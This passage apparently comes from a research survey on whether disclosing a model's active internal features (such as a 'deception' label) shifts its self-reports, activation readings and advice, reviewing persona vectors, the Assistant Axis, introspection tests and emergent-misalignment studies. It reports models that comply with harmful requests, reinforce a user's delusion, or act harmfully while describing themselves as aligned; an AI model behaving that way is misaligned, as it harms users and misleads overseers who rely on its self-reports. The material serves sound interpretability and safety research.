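Here $\theta$ is a cutoff. The model received a series of sentences with their scores, without an explanation of what the scores measured, and then had to predict the score of a new sentence.

Llama-3.1-8B improved as it saw more examples, and it did best when $w$ was the direction that separates moral from immoral sentences. It did worse on directions with no clear meaning, particularly those that accounted for little of the variation in its activations. In every case it fell well short of an ideal observer, the researchers' estimate of the best possible performance. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of their internal activity.

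But a person could learn the moral version of the task by reading the sentences. Lindsey also points out that the model might use what the example sentences have in common without checking its activations. Results for the directions with no clear meaning are harder to explain this way. Still, each sentence largely determines the activations it produces, so a pattern in the wording could predict the scores for these directions too.

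Aoki and colleagues describe a simpler case of the same problem, involving temperature, the setting that controls how random a language model's word choices are. Song and colleagues found that a model asked to write a "crazy" sentence generally reported a high temperature, and one asked for a "factual" sentence generally reported a low one, whatever the real setting was. A different model that read the same text could guess the temperature just as well, so the first model's report was an inference from its own writing.

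The problem is more serious when the model has to change its state. Ji-An and colleagues asked models to imitate the sentences with a given score, and the readings moved in the right direction. Aoki and colleagues object that a model can do this by writing text that fits the score. If the examples that scored 1 are about kindness, the model writes about helping someone, and those words produce the reading. Similarly, a model told that its deception feature is active might write a dishonest sales pitch, and the next reading would be high even if the model had no access to the activation behind the first reading.

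In another version, Ji-An and colleagues supplied the sentence themselves. The readings still moved, but much less. Aoki and colleagues argue that this doesn't fully answer the objection, because the model may have been planning its own sentence to fit the examples, and that plan could have affected its activations while it processed the supplied words.

Their own design removes both of these routes. The model repeats one fixed sentence, so it can't raise the score by choosing different words. It receives only a number that names no trait, and the conversation contains no examples to imitate, so it has no stated target to plan for. To raise the score reliably, it would have to discover how the number relates to its own activations.

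Aoki and colleagues rewarded one state in some sessions and its opposite in others, then compared the final readings and the models' own verdicts on the sentence. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a statistically significant difference in the expected direction. Qwen3-8B showed such a difference in 19 of its 30 comparisons, but the larger Qwen3-32B did so in only 6 of 30. All the effects were small, and those on the readings were under half a standard deviation.

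This is weak evidence that models lack the ability. The probes that produced the scores were right only 73.1% of the time on average, and the models had to find the target by trial and error. Aoki and colleagues say that success would show privileged access to internal states but that failure doesn't rule it out.

Another experiment by Lindsey suggests that a model can change its activations even when the sentence it writes is fixed. Claude models were told to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums," while copying out a sentence. They represented the word more strongly than when told not to think about it, though even when told not to, they represented it slightly more strongly than normal. Promising a reward for thinking about the word worked almost as well as a direct instruction.

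The two experiments used different models and tasks, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, models readily changed their activations when the prompt named the concept, but had only small and inconsistent success when they received just a number. This suggests that a disclosed label, which names the concept, could shift a model's activations more than an unexplained score would.

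## Telling a model it is agreeable, cautious or superintelligent

A prompt that names a concept can shift a model's activations, but someone asking which laptop to buy is affected only if the model's advice changes. Several experiments come closer to testing for such a change. Researchers tell a model what kind of character it is, ask it to describe itself, and then give it a task in which the trait ought to matter. These experiments are only analogous to telling a model which of its features are active, because they use descriptions rather than feature readings.

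### An agreeable character and a moral dilemma

*The Personality Illusion* tested 12 post-trained models, from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one experiment, the prompt described the model with words such as "agreeable, cooperative, empathetic." The researchers tried three wordings of this persona. One was a plain description, and the other two were closer to instructions. They compared the results with those from default prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant."

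Each model filled in a standard personality questionnaire, rating statements about itself from 1 to 5. It also took a sycophancy test based on Solomon Asch's experiments on conformity:

1. The model reads a moral dilemma with no objectively correct answer and replies yes or no.
2. It sees the same dilemma again, but now a user gives the opposite answer and calls it the more ethical choice.
3. It replies yes or no again. Switching to the user's answer counts as sycophancy.

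The researchers reported both results as a coefficient, β, which is easy to misread. It does not say how much the persona raised a score. They worked backward, using the score to predict whether the persona had been in the prompt:

$$\log \frac{P(\text{persona})}{P(\text{default})} = \beta z + \text{other terms}$$

Here $z$ is the score in standard deviations, and the other terms adjust for factors such as which model gave the answer. Each increase of one standard deviation in the score multiplies the odds that the persona was present by $e^{\beta}$.

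For agreeableness, as self-reported on the questionnaire, β was 3.95 (p < .001), which multiplies the odds that the persona was present by about 52. If the probability was 50% beforehand, the higher score would raise it to 98%. For sycophancy, as measured by the dilemmas, β was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which would raise the probability only to just under 51%.

Even a small shift gives a large β if the scores otherwise hardly vary, so these figures don't mean that the persona changed self-reports 130 times as much as behavior. The result for sycophancy also depended on the wording of the persona. Across the three wordings, β ranged from −0.05 to 0.32, and some of this variation was statistically significant. A β of 0.32 would raise a 50% chance of a sycophantic response to 58%, so at least one wording may have made the models slightly more sycophantic.

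A matching experiment tested self-control with a persona such as "disciplined, persistent, goal-oriented". It measured behavior with the Columbia Card Task, a gambling game in which the model faces 32 face-down cards and says in advance how many it will turn over. Good cards earn points, while a bad card loses points and ends the game. Self-reported self-regulation again predicted the persona well (β between 2.2 and 2.9), but the number of cards the model chose did not (β between −0.14 and 0.20, none significant).

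The self-control persona had an even clearer effect on self-reported conscientiousness (β of 4.2 to 4.8) than on self-regulation. Words such as "disciplined" and "organized" are close to what conscientiousness questionnaires ask about, so the models may have been rephrasing the description, which they can do without changing how they approach anything else.

### Could these tasks have shown a change?

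An agreeable person is kind and cooperative but can still stick to a moral judgment. The researchers expected an effect because psychologists have linked agreeableness to ingratiating behavior in people, but the two traits are different. A persona described as "eager to please" would have been a more direct test.

The average over 12 models may also hide effects in individual models. Without personas, small models that rated themselves as more agreeable were less sycophantic, while large models that did so were more sycophantic. Both associations were statistically significant, but they largely canceled out in the combined data. An agreeable persona could likewise have made some models more sycophantic and others less.

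The dilemmas cover only a narrow kind of sycophancy. Since no answer is objectively wrong, a model that switches to the user's view may do so because that view is reasonable. A one-word reply also can't contain flattery or softened criticism. Nor do the dilemmas test whether a model will confirm a false claim, such as a user's claim that the expensive laptop is the safer choice because its warranty covers everything.

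The card game has a different problem, because its prompt tells the model to maximize its total points. Suppose that one of the 32 cards is bad, each good card earns 10 points and the bad card costs 100. After $k$ good cards, the expected value of turning over one more is

$$\frac{10(31-k)-100}{32-k}$$

This is positive until the model has turned over 21 cards, so a disciplined model and a reckless one would choose about the same number if both did the arithmetic and followed the instruction. The persona could affect the result only if a model did the arithmetic badly or cared about something besides points.

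Another possible explanation is that human personality traits don't describe language models well. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) tested this with 300 new statements about behaviors such as sycophantic agreement and refusing harmless requests. The 25 models answered each statement 30 times. Their self-reports still didn't match their behavior, except on verbosity. Better questions alone therefore don't seem to close the gap, though the study didn't assign the models traits.

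The models tested in *The Personality Illusion* are also old by the standards of late 2026, and none of them reasons at length before answering. A reasoning model might work out what an agreeable character would do in a dilemma, or it might conclude that the description is irrelevant to the question.

### Monks and private equity partners

A larger experiment did find a link between agreeableness and sycophancy. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, had 13 small open-weight models play 275 characters. The published examples of the character descriptions give an occupation and an outlook, such as a monk who prays for the relief of the world's suffering and a private equity partner who buys struggling manufacturers and strips their assets. The descriptions didn't label the characters as agreeable or disagreeable.

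Each model rated every character on 40 statements about trust, altruism, cooperation and sympathy, which gave the character an agreeableness score. The model then replied in character to 4,950 messages in which a user stated an opinion and asked for agreement. For example, one user wanted schools to abolish grades. The researchers scored agreement as 100%, disagreement as 0%, and partial agreement or partial disagreement as 50%.

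In nine of the 13 models, characters with higher agreeableness scores agreed with users more. The correlation was highest in Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.87. It was negative in three of the other models, including the largest model, GPT-OSS 20B (−0.48). The smallest model, Qwen 3 0.6B, agreed with almost everything, whichever character it played.

A high correlation means that two scores rise together closely, but not that either rises far. The table gives average agreement for some of the models, with the characters divided at each model's median agreeableness score:

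| Model | No character | Less agreeable characters | More agreeable characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | 1.0% | 9.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 46% | 24.6% | 32.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 40% | 29.7% | 34.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 12% | 3.2% | 9.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 39% | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 37% | 61.6% | 56.7% |

Llama's more agreeable characters agreed about nine times as much as the less agreeable ones, but the difference was only 8 percentage points. Both groups agreed far less than Llama did with no character at all. (The paper's abstract mentions a standardized effect as large as 2.33, but the largest in its tables is 1.28.)

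The table also explains much of the apparent conflict with *The Personality Illusion*, which compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant. Shah and colleagues mainly compared characters with one another, including some quite ruthless ones. Their more agreeable characters were less sycophantic than the default assistant in nine of the 13 models. Neither study gives much reason to expect that calling an assistant agreeable will make it more sycophantic.

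The choice of models can't be the whole explanation, because both studies included Qwen 2.5 7B. The amount of data probably matters too, since Shah and colleagues had 4,950 replies for each character and could detect differences of a few percentage points that a smaller test might miss.

The two studies also measured sycophancy differently. In the dilemma task, the model answers on its own first, so a changed answer is evidence of the user's influence. Shah and colleagues didn't ask what each character thought before the user gave an opinion. A private equity partner who rejects a user's views on wealth may disagree with them, and a monk who accepts them may really agree. Some of the correlation could come from the characters' opinions rather than a wish to please. Researchers could test this by presenting each opinion and its opposite in separate conversations, since a character that agrees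 with both is probably trying to please the user.

The most important difference for disclosure may be that a biography implies more about what to say than a trait word does. The description of the monk implies beliefs about money, suffering and duty that are relevant to many of the users' opinions. The word "agreeable" implies much less about what to say on school grades. A feature label such as "sycophancy" is more like the trait word.

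### Cautious words and risky choices

Kocielnik and colleagues used both steering and prompts to study risk-taking. Steering with directions built from trait descriptions changed questionnaire answers but not gambling choices. Their comparison of prompts is more relevant here, because telling a model which features are active also uses text.

For this comparison, they put the texts behind the steering directions into the system prompt. Some described a person, for example someone who "seeks thrills and adventure." Others concerned the gambling game itself. Each text had a risk-seeking and a cautious version. The researchers measured how far the difference between the two versions moved the model's gambling choices, $b$, and its questionnaire answers, $s$, then calculated a behavioral share:

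$$\frac{b}{|b|+|s|}$$

A share of 0.5 means that gambling choices and questionnaire answers moved equally far in the intended direction, and a share of 0 means that only the questionnaire answers moved. The median share was 0.51 for texts about the game and 0.15 for trait descriptions. With a typical trait description, questionnaire answers therefore moved nearly six times as far as gambling choices.

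But in all four models, every trait description tested as a prompt moved gambling choices in the intended direction, though sometimes only slightly. The largest share, 0.44, came from OLMo with a personality profile that didn't mention risk. Prompts were also about 11 times as strong as steering at its standard setting. The steering results therefore don't rule out a modest effect from text, and a disclosure could have one too.

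A weak effect was easier to detect in the prompting experiment than in the card game in *The Personality Illusion*, because the prompting experiment compared opposite descriptions. A thrill-seeker and a cautious person are further apart than a disciplined character and an ordinary assistant.

Stronger steering didn't make the trait descriptions change behavior reliably. Even at eight times the standard strength, their average effect on gambling was no larger than random directions could produce. At twice the standard strength, two directions meant to make Qwen take more risks made it more cautious with the cards.

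To bring behavior and self-report into line, Kocielnik and colleagues had to combine a direction that changed behavior, $B$, with one that changed self-report, $S$:

$$v = \text{normalize}\left[(1-w)B \pm wS\right]$$

The weight $w$ sets the balance between them. With a plus sign, gambling choices and questionnaire answers moved together in 91% of cases, while with a minus sign they moved in opposite directions in 77% of cases (69–89% depending on the model). The researchers could therefore make a model describe itself as more cautious while it took bigger gambles. This should have been much harder if one disposition firmly controlled both what a model said and what it did.

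The models may not have had a general disposition toward risk for a description of a risk-taker to activate. Kocielnik and colleagues also used a game in which a player earns more by pumping up a balloon but loses everything if it bursts. Steering directions built from a model's choices in one game kept only about 7% of their effect in the other.

People show a similar pattern, so the gap may not be specific to language models. In a large human study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, questionnaires about risk agreed with one another, but behavioral tests agreed only weakly with one another and with the questionnaires.

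All four models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers measured the probabilities that a model assigned to possible answers instead of letting it write one. The results from the balloon game need particular care because valid answers received only about 4% of the total probability, so the models would rarely have given them.

### Claude as a superintelligence

In a small test in 2025, a researcher told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was superintelligent and had it play 30 text adventure games in which lying and betrayal often earn points. Claude behaved slightly worse than it did with an ordinary prompt. But it played each game only once with each prompt, and the differences were not statistically significant. The prompt also told Claude to use its superintelligence to choose the best action every turn, so even a clear difference could have come from that instruction.

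The researcher then gave Claude 400 harmful requests. Claude refused more of them when told that it was superintelligent, though one would expect it to refuse fewer if it were playing the treacherous machine from science fiction. A hand-picked example of its reasoning suggests one explanation. When a user asked for malware that could evade antivirus software, the ordinary Claude complied because it thought it couldn't write anything sophisticated enough to be dangerous, while the Claude that had been told it was superintelligent thought it could.

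The whole project took about four days, and the example may not be typical. But it illustrates how a description could change a model's behavior by changing what the model predicts its actions will lead to, without making it act out a trait. A deception label could likewise lead a model to tell the user to read the warranty, because the model infers that its own advice is unreliable.

### Descriptions that reach behavior

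The clearest difference in these studies is between descriptions of a character and text about the task itself. The distinction between descriptions and commands doesn't fully explain the results, because a set of first-person statements had more effect than a command in Kocielnik and colleagues' card game. The statements, which included "I intend to follow a gain-seeking strategy consistently," had a median behavioral share of 0.56. The command, which began "Take maximum risks. Flip as many cards as possible," had a share of 0.36. Unlike a character description such as "seeks thrills," the statements named the game and a strategy for it. They also came with an explanation of the game and an instruction to answer as a participant, so the sentences about intention may not account for the whole effect.

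Surface cues such as "as many cards as possible" also contribute more to the command's effect than to that of the statements of intention. After Kocielnik and colleagues removed such cues, the steering direction built from the command kept 7–17% of its effect on behavior, while the one built from the statements kept 25–44%.

Even a question about a specific task can affect what a model does next. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* asked 11 models how firmly they intended to follow a policy, then gave them a task to which it applied, without telling them to be consistent. On a sycophancy task similar to the moral dilemmas, stated intentions predicted behavior when the questions and the task were in the same conversation (r = 0.47), but not when they were in separate ones (r = −0.07).

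The models described their intentions fairly consistently in both setups, but their sycophancy in one was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. The researchers conclude that the questions and answers already in the conversation influenced the behavior. Text in the context can therefore change sycophancy on this kind of task, so it is less likely that *The Personality Illusion* found so little simply because the task was insensitive. The experiment doesn't show whether the question or the model's own answer had more influence.

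Giving the models 30 different, richer character descriptions made their self-reports more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but it didn't reliably make those reports better predictors of behavior. For sycophancy, the correlation between self-report and behavior in separate conversations rose only to 0.09. For honesty, which the researchers measured by how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, it fell from 0.53 to 0.38.

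Much of this evidence comes from one group. Kocielnik worked on *The Personality Illusion*, the experiments with stated intentions, and the risk-taking study. All three use the same card game. Independent tests with other tasks would make the pattern more convincing.

If the pattern holds for feature readings, a broad label such as "deception" should change a model's description of itself more easily than its advice about laptops. A label such as "leaving out warranty exclusions" should affect the advice more because it describes something the model can do in its next reply. But a specific label also looks more like an instruction, or like a reminder to mention the battery, so a change in the advice would be weaker evidence that the model had come to see the Assistant as dishonest.

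## Whether self-description, internal persona signals and conduct move together

If a label changes a model's advice, researchers can look inside the model for the reason. A model that has come to represent the Assistant as dishonest should differ internally from one that has only picked up a hint about warranties. Researchers can therefore compare how the model describes itself, what its activations indicate about its character, and what it does. If all three always changed together, a model's agreement with a deception label would be an early warning about its advice. Several experiments have measured two of the three, and a few have measured all three.

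### How a persona vector is made

A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. With an SAE, researchers find a feature and then name it. With a persona vector, they choose the trait first and then look for its direction. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual method, which builds on work by Chen and colleagues in 2025:

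1. The researchers write pairs of opposing prompts, one that brings out the trait and one that suppresses it.
2. The model answers the same questions under both kinds of prompt.
3. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The researchers keep only coherent answers that express what the prompt asked for.
4. They average the activations at one layer over the words of each remaining answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.

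The vector is the difference between the two averages:

$$v = \bar{h}^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}$$

Here $\bar{h}^{+}$ comes from the answers with the trait and $\bar{h}^{-}$ from those without it. To take a reading, researchers measure how far a new set of activations $a$ extends in that direction:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

Naming the trait before extracting its vector avoids the mistakes of an automatic labeler, but the vector can still capture something other than the trait. The prompts used to extract it are usually instructions, as in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which extracts vectors for 53 traits. A sycophancy vector may therefore partly reflect the instruction to flatter, just as a deception probe may detect the instruction to deceive.

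A single label may also cover several behaviors. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) found that sycophancy in small Llama models fell into two clusters. Detectors trained on one cluster worked well there but poorly on the other, so a low sycophancy reading might rule out only one kind of sycophancy.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also extracted vectors from OLMo-3-7B, an open model, throughout its pre-training. The model couldn't yet follow instructions, so they described a character called Alex who was, for example, intent on causing harm, and had the model continue the text. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pre-training, and these early vectors could still steer the finished assistant. As with the emotion vectors made from stories, directions learned from text about characters also affected the Assistant, which supports the persona account.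 But the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (1 would mean the same direction and 0 no overlap). Two vectors with the same name can therefore both steer a model but give different readings of the same conversation.

### A reading before the first reply

Researchers can read a persona vector before a model has written anything. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, did this to show people what sort of chatbot their system prompt was likely to produce. They built vectors for eight traits in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. Another model then wrote 25 test prompts for each trait, five at each level of intensity from 1 to 5. Karny and colleagues read the vector at the last token of each prompt and calculated how much of the variation in the readings the requested level explained:

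| Trait | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Empathy, sociality, formality, funniness, toxicity | 73–90% |
| Sycophancy, encouragement | 56–57% |
| Hallucination (making things up) | 34% |

For most traits, a system prompt moves the reading roughly as its writer intended. The fit is probably slightly overstated, because Karny and colleagues chose the layer that gave the best results on these same prompts. They also compared the readings only with what the prompts instructed, not with the chatbot's later replies. They built the vectors from instructions too, such as one to respond with detachment and dismiss the person's emotions. A network given an instruction to be cold will represent coldness whether or not its replies are cold.

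The same gap affects Karny and colleagues' study of 80 users, who predicted how strongly their own chatbots would show each of 15 traits. The predictions differed significantly from the readings for 11 traits, which Karny and colleagues interpret as users misjudging their chatbots. But the users may have been right if the readings did not reliably predict what the chatbots would say.

Shorter prompts produced more extreme readings even when they meant the same thing, and readings were stable only for complete, properly punctuated sentences. A disclosure such as "Your deception feature is active." is one short sentence, so its length could partly explain a large reading at its full stop.

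### Leaving the Assistant

A vector for one trait doesn't indicate whether the model is still playing its usual part. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that does. They used three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and had each play 275 characters, including an editor, a jester and a hive mind. Every character answered 240 questions under five different prompts. The researchers then subtracted the average activations of the characters that the model had fully adopted from those of the ordinary Assistant:

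$$v_A = \bar{h}_{\text{Assistant}} - \bar{h}_{\text{characters}}$$

This direction is called the Assistant Axis, and a higher reading on it means that the model more closely resembles its usual self rather than some other character. A separate analysis of how the characters differ produced a similar direction, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other.

To see what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to the Assistant during coding and writing, but moved well away from it when users worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI.

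The researchers then grouped the users' messages by their effect. Messages before low readings included emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice, demands to describe what being an AI feels like, and pushes for the model to reflect on its own workings. In one such push, the user accused the model of "still hedging" and of performing a routine about its training constraints. Clearly defined tasks, technical questions, editing and practical advice kept the readings high.

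A disclosure could therefore shift the persona whatever trait it names. Both "Your deception feature is active" and "Your tennis feature is active" turn the conversation toward the model's internal workings. Templeton and colleagues found a related effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. When a user asked the model how it felt, one active feature represented an AI that becomes self-aware and escapes human control. They point out that this doesn't mean the model had such plans. But if questions about an AI's inner life activate features related to stories about dangerous machines, a disclosure might do the same before the named trait has any effect.

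Telling a model which features are active might not shift its persona much. The messages that shifted models away from the Assistant persona were mostly insistent, and many were about consciousness. A reading presented as a line in a log more closely resembles the technical messages that kept them in it. Asking the model "Is it true? Look inside yourself and tell me" would probably shift the persona more than the reading itself.

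The effect might also be brief. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77), but hardly predicted how far that reply had moved from the previous one (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message, not on where it was before. If the user follows the disclosure with "Which one should I buy?", the model may move back to its earlier position. It would have less chance to recover if a monitor attached a reading to every message.

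### From the axis to behavior

Lu and colleagues also tested whether a model behaved worse after moving away from the Assistant persona. They created 2,750 opening exchanges in which a model took on a character and answered a harmless question, then followed each with 440 harmful requests. The further the first reply was from the Assistant persona, the more often the model complied with the harmful requests, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. First replies closest to the Assistant persona very rarely led to harmful answers.

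Distance from the Assistant persona doesn't determine behavior on its own, though. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues think that moving away from the Assistant makes harmful traits possible without selecting them. Telling a model which of its features are active might therefore change its persona in two steps, though nobody has tested this. Talk about the model's internals would weaken the Assistant persona, and the word "deception" would then influence which character replaces it. A "tennis" label would weaken the Assistant persona without influencing which character replaces it.

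The axis also has a causal effect. Lu and colleagues set a minimum reading, $\tau$, and corrected the activations $h$ whenever they fell below it, a method they call activation capping. With $v_A$ scaled to length 1, the correction is

$$h \leftarrow h - v_A \cdot \min(h \cdot v_A - \tau,\; 0)$$

If the reading is below the minimum, the formula adds back exactly the shortfall; otherwise it changes nothing. With suitable settings, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that told the model to play a harmful character, without lowering its scores on tests of ability. In these experiments, an internal persona signal influenced the model's conduct as well as accompanying it.

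In one conversation, Qwen's self-description, internal reading and behavior changed together. A simulated user kept telling Qwen that it was more than a pattern matcher. Qwen began with careful statements about its awareness, but its internal reading fell as the user pressed on. When the user mentioned that relatives were worried, Qwen replied that the user wasn't losing touch with reality. With activation capping and the same messages, Qwen stayed measured about AI consciousness and didn't encourage the delusion. The researchers chose this conversation as an illustration, so it is weak evidence of how often the three change together. It also isn't an example of a label causing the change, because the user argued with Qwen over many turns.

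None of the three models was a leading model even when the study appeared, and none reasoned at length before answering. The users were simulated, and real people may not push so steadily in one direction.

### Long coding sessions

Coding may not keep a model in its usual persona for as long as those short conversations suggest. Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied 57 real sessions with coding agents in *ContextEcho*, some with thousands of steps. They copied a session at a chosen point, told the model in the copy to set the task aside, and asked it a question such as what its favorite programming language was. A model might say in a fresh chat that it has no preferences, but name Python and explain why after a long session.

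A judge scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how much it sounded like the usual assistant. For comparison, Ding and colleagues replaced the session with meaningless filler text of the same length. In a test of 23 models on one session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after the filler. The change was often present at the earliest point they measured and didn't keep growing.

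This is compatible with the Assistant Axis results. Lu and colleagues read activations while the model was replying about code, whereas Ding and colleagues asked the model about itself and didn't measure its activations. A model could do its work as the Assistant and still describe itself differently when asked.

A model that starts to express preferences may also become better at one task and worse at another. When models continued the job they had been doing, they used tools more accurately with the session in the context, which Ding and colleagues attribute to the useful information in it. But when the user wanted a single bash command with no introduction or formatting, the session made some models break that rule and write much longer answers.

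The session's content mattered little, since a shuffled session or one from an unrelated project had about the same effect. Inserting one short exchange that reminded the model how to answer restored its usual manner, but comparisons with placebo exchanges suggested that much of this was a general reset rather than a response to the reminder's content. An inserted disclosure could likewise change how a model talks about itself for reasons unrelated to the trait the disclosure names.

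### Asking changes the reading

In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) compared models' self-reports with internal readings taken both before and after asking for the report. They used eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters and built directions for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity in much the same way as persona vectors. In 100 conversations per model, they asked for a rating after every turn, such as how happy the model was from 0 to 9, then removed the question so that it couldn't affect the rest of the conversation.

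The ratings had little to do with the readings taken during the previous reply. Over ten turns, the average readings for happiness, interest and focus fell while the ratings for them rose. The ratings matched better with readings taken just after the question, at the point where the model was about to answer:

| Reading taken | Change in rating for each standard deviation of the reading |
|---|---|
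| During the reply before the question | 0.02 to 0.11 standard deviations |
| Just after the question | 0.09 to 0.33 standard deviations |

Asking the question changed the state it was meant to measure. It moved the reading by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the user's real next message. Asking how long the model's previous reply had been, with no mention of feelings, moved the reading just as much.

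To isolate the effect of a disclosed label on a later reading, an experimenter should compare the disclosure with another interruption, such as a note about the length of the last reply.

The ratings carried some information, since steering along a direction changed the matching rating as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and trait. But a rating was more closely related to its own direction than to the other three in only 9 of the 32, and ratings changed little when the question asked about the user's feelings instead of the model's. If the same is true of honesty, a model that rates itself as deceptive after a disclosure may be accurately reporting a state that the disclosure and the question just created. That state might be a general negative reaction to dishonesty, including the seller's, and might be gone by the time the user asks about the laptops.

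These models were fairly small, and the states were moods or habits of attention. Larger models in the study were no better at reporting the state they had been in before the question.

### A kinder way of asking

Anthropic ran a similar comparison on a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's system card (April 2026), a report on its behavior and risks, includes readings of emotion directions while the model answered 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as "How do you feel about this conversation ending?" The researchers reworded 90 of the questions to sound positive. One of these asked whether the model found it meaningful that each of its connections begins with a person choosing to talk to it.

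The rewording had a small effect on the readings just before the reply. Zero on this scale is the reading for simple factual questions:

| Message | Sadness | Joy |
|---|---|---|
| Question about the model's circumstances | 0.014 | −0.004 |
| The same, worded positively | 0.007 | 0 |
| Message from a distressed user | 0.043 | −0.028 |

Sadness fell by half, but the drop was only about a quarter of the difference between an ordinary question and a message from a distressed user. Anthropic calls the changes minor.

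The system card also follows one pair of replies word by word. The model's activations were more positive while it read the kinder question than while it read the ordinary one, but this difference disappeared before the reply began and was still absent in its first part. A slight difference returned in the next paragraph. One pair can't establish how long such effects usually last, but it suggests that measuring activations while the model reads a disclosure could greatly overstate the effect on the advice that follows, and that checking only the first sentence of the advice might miss a later change.

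The internal readings correlated only moderately (0.18 to 0.46) with the emotions a judge saw in the replies. In one reply, the model described something like resistance but said it was "not distress exactly." The judge found little emotion in the reply, while the reading for depression was two standard deviations above average. The model was writing about distress, which can be enough to raise such a reading, so the high reading is not necessarily evidence of a hidden feeling.

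Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, questions whether these directions represent emotions. They may partly reflect the model's situation, such as having few options left or being watched, because people describe such situations in emotional language. In experiments Peiris cites from the same system card, steering toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common. Steering toward "paranoia" or "perfectionist" made the model stop and think. Although paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait, either could put the model in a situation that calls for care.

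On this view, a model told "Your deception feature is active" might mainly learn that someone is checking it for lies. Its deception reading could then rise while its advice became more careful. Peiris proposes this as a hypothesis. The system card does not report the tests that would settle it, such as comparing emotion directions with SAE features when a model conceals something.

### Harmful models that call themselves aligned

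Prompts and questions may change a model only briefly, so a mismatch between its activations and its self-description could be due to timing. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrow set of examples, changes a model more lastingly. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned six versions of Qwen 2.5 32B, each on one kind of bad example. The harmful behavior spread to unrelated subjects, as it had in earlier work with a model trained on insecure code.

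The researchers asked each version 350 questions on sensitive subjects, ten times each, and recorded how many questions led to at least one clearly harmful answer. They also showed each version descriptions of two AI systems, one plainly aligned (safe and well-intentioned) and one plainly misaligned, and asked which it resembled:

| Training examples | Questions with a harmful answer | Chose the misaligned description |
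|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports advice, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues call the models in the first row coherent personas because their self-description matches their behavior. The other three are inverted personas, which behave harmfully but identify as the aligned system. The bad security advice model had the highest harm rate of the six but never chose the misaligned description.

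The same split appeared when the models had to pick out their own answers. Given a real answer and an invented one of the opposite kind, the coherent models recognized their most harmful answers 88–99% of the time. The insecure code model recognized its harmless answers 97% of the time but its most harmful ones only 14% of the time, well below the 50% expected from guessing, because it usually chose the invented harmless answer instead. Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division into coherent and inverted models, though less sharply.

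The 0% scores exaggerate how strongly the inverted models favored the aligned description. Each question had only two options, and the researchers counted the majority answer over ten attempts, so a model that chose the aligned description only slightly more often could score 0%. On a scale where 1 is fully misaligned, these models rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original Qwen. Training had changed their self-description, but not enough to reverse the choice. The example of a misaligned description is also about gender roles, so a model that gives reckless legal advice might reasonably not choose it.

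Weckauff and colleagues also found two directions in the models' activations, one separating harmful from harmless answers and the other separating self-ratings as misaligned from self-ratings as aligned. These directions were nearly at right angles within every model, so movement along one implied almost nothing about movement along the other. The harm directions were similar across models. The bad medical advice model identified as misaligned, while the security and legal models identified as aligned, but its harm direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with theirs. Among these models, internal signals and behavior had more in common with each other than either had with self-description.

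The right angles between the two directions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers took one direction from answers to questions about the world and the other from answers to questionnaires. Such different tasks could produce unrelated directions on their own. The coherent models' directions were also at right angles, so the angles can't explain why only some models described themselves accurately.

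### Self-ratings after retraining

A study with a more encouraging conclusion came out two months earlier, with Weckauff among its authors. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured harmful behavior, asked the models what they would prefer to do in various situations, and had them rate themselves. All three measures run from 0 to 1, and the original models scored close to 0:

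| Average of three sizes | Harmful behavior | Stated intentions | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

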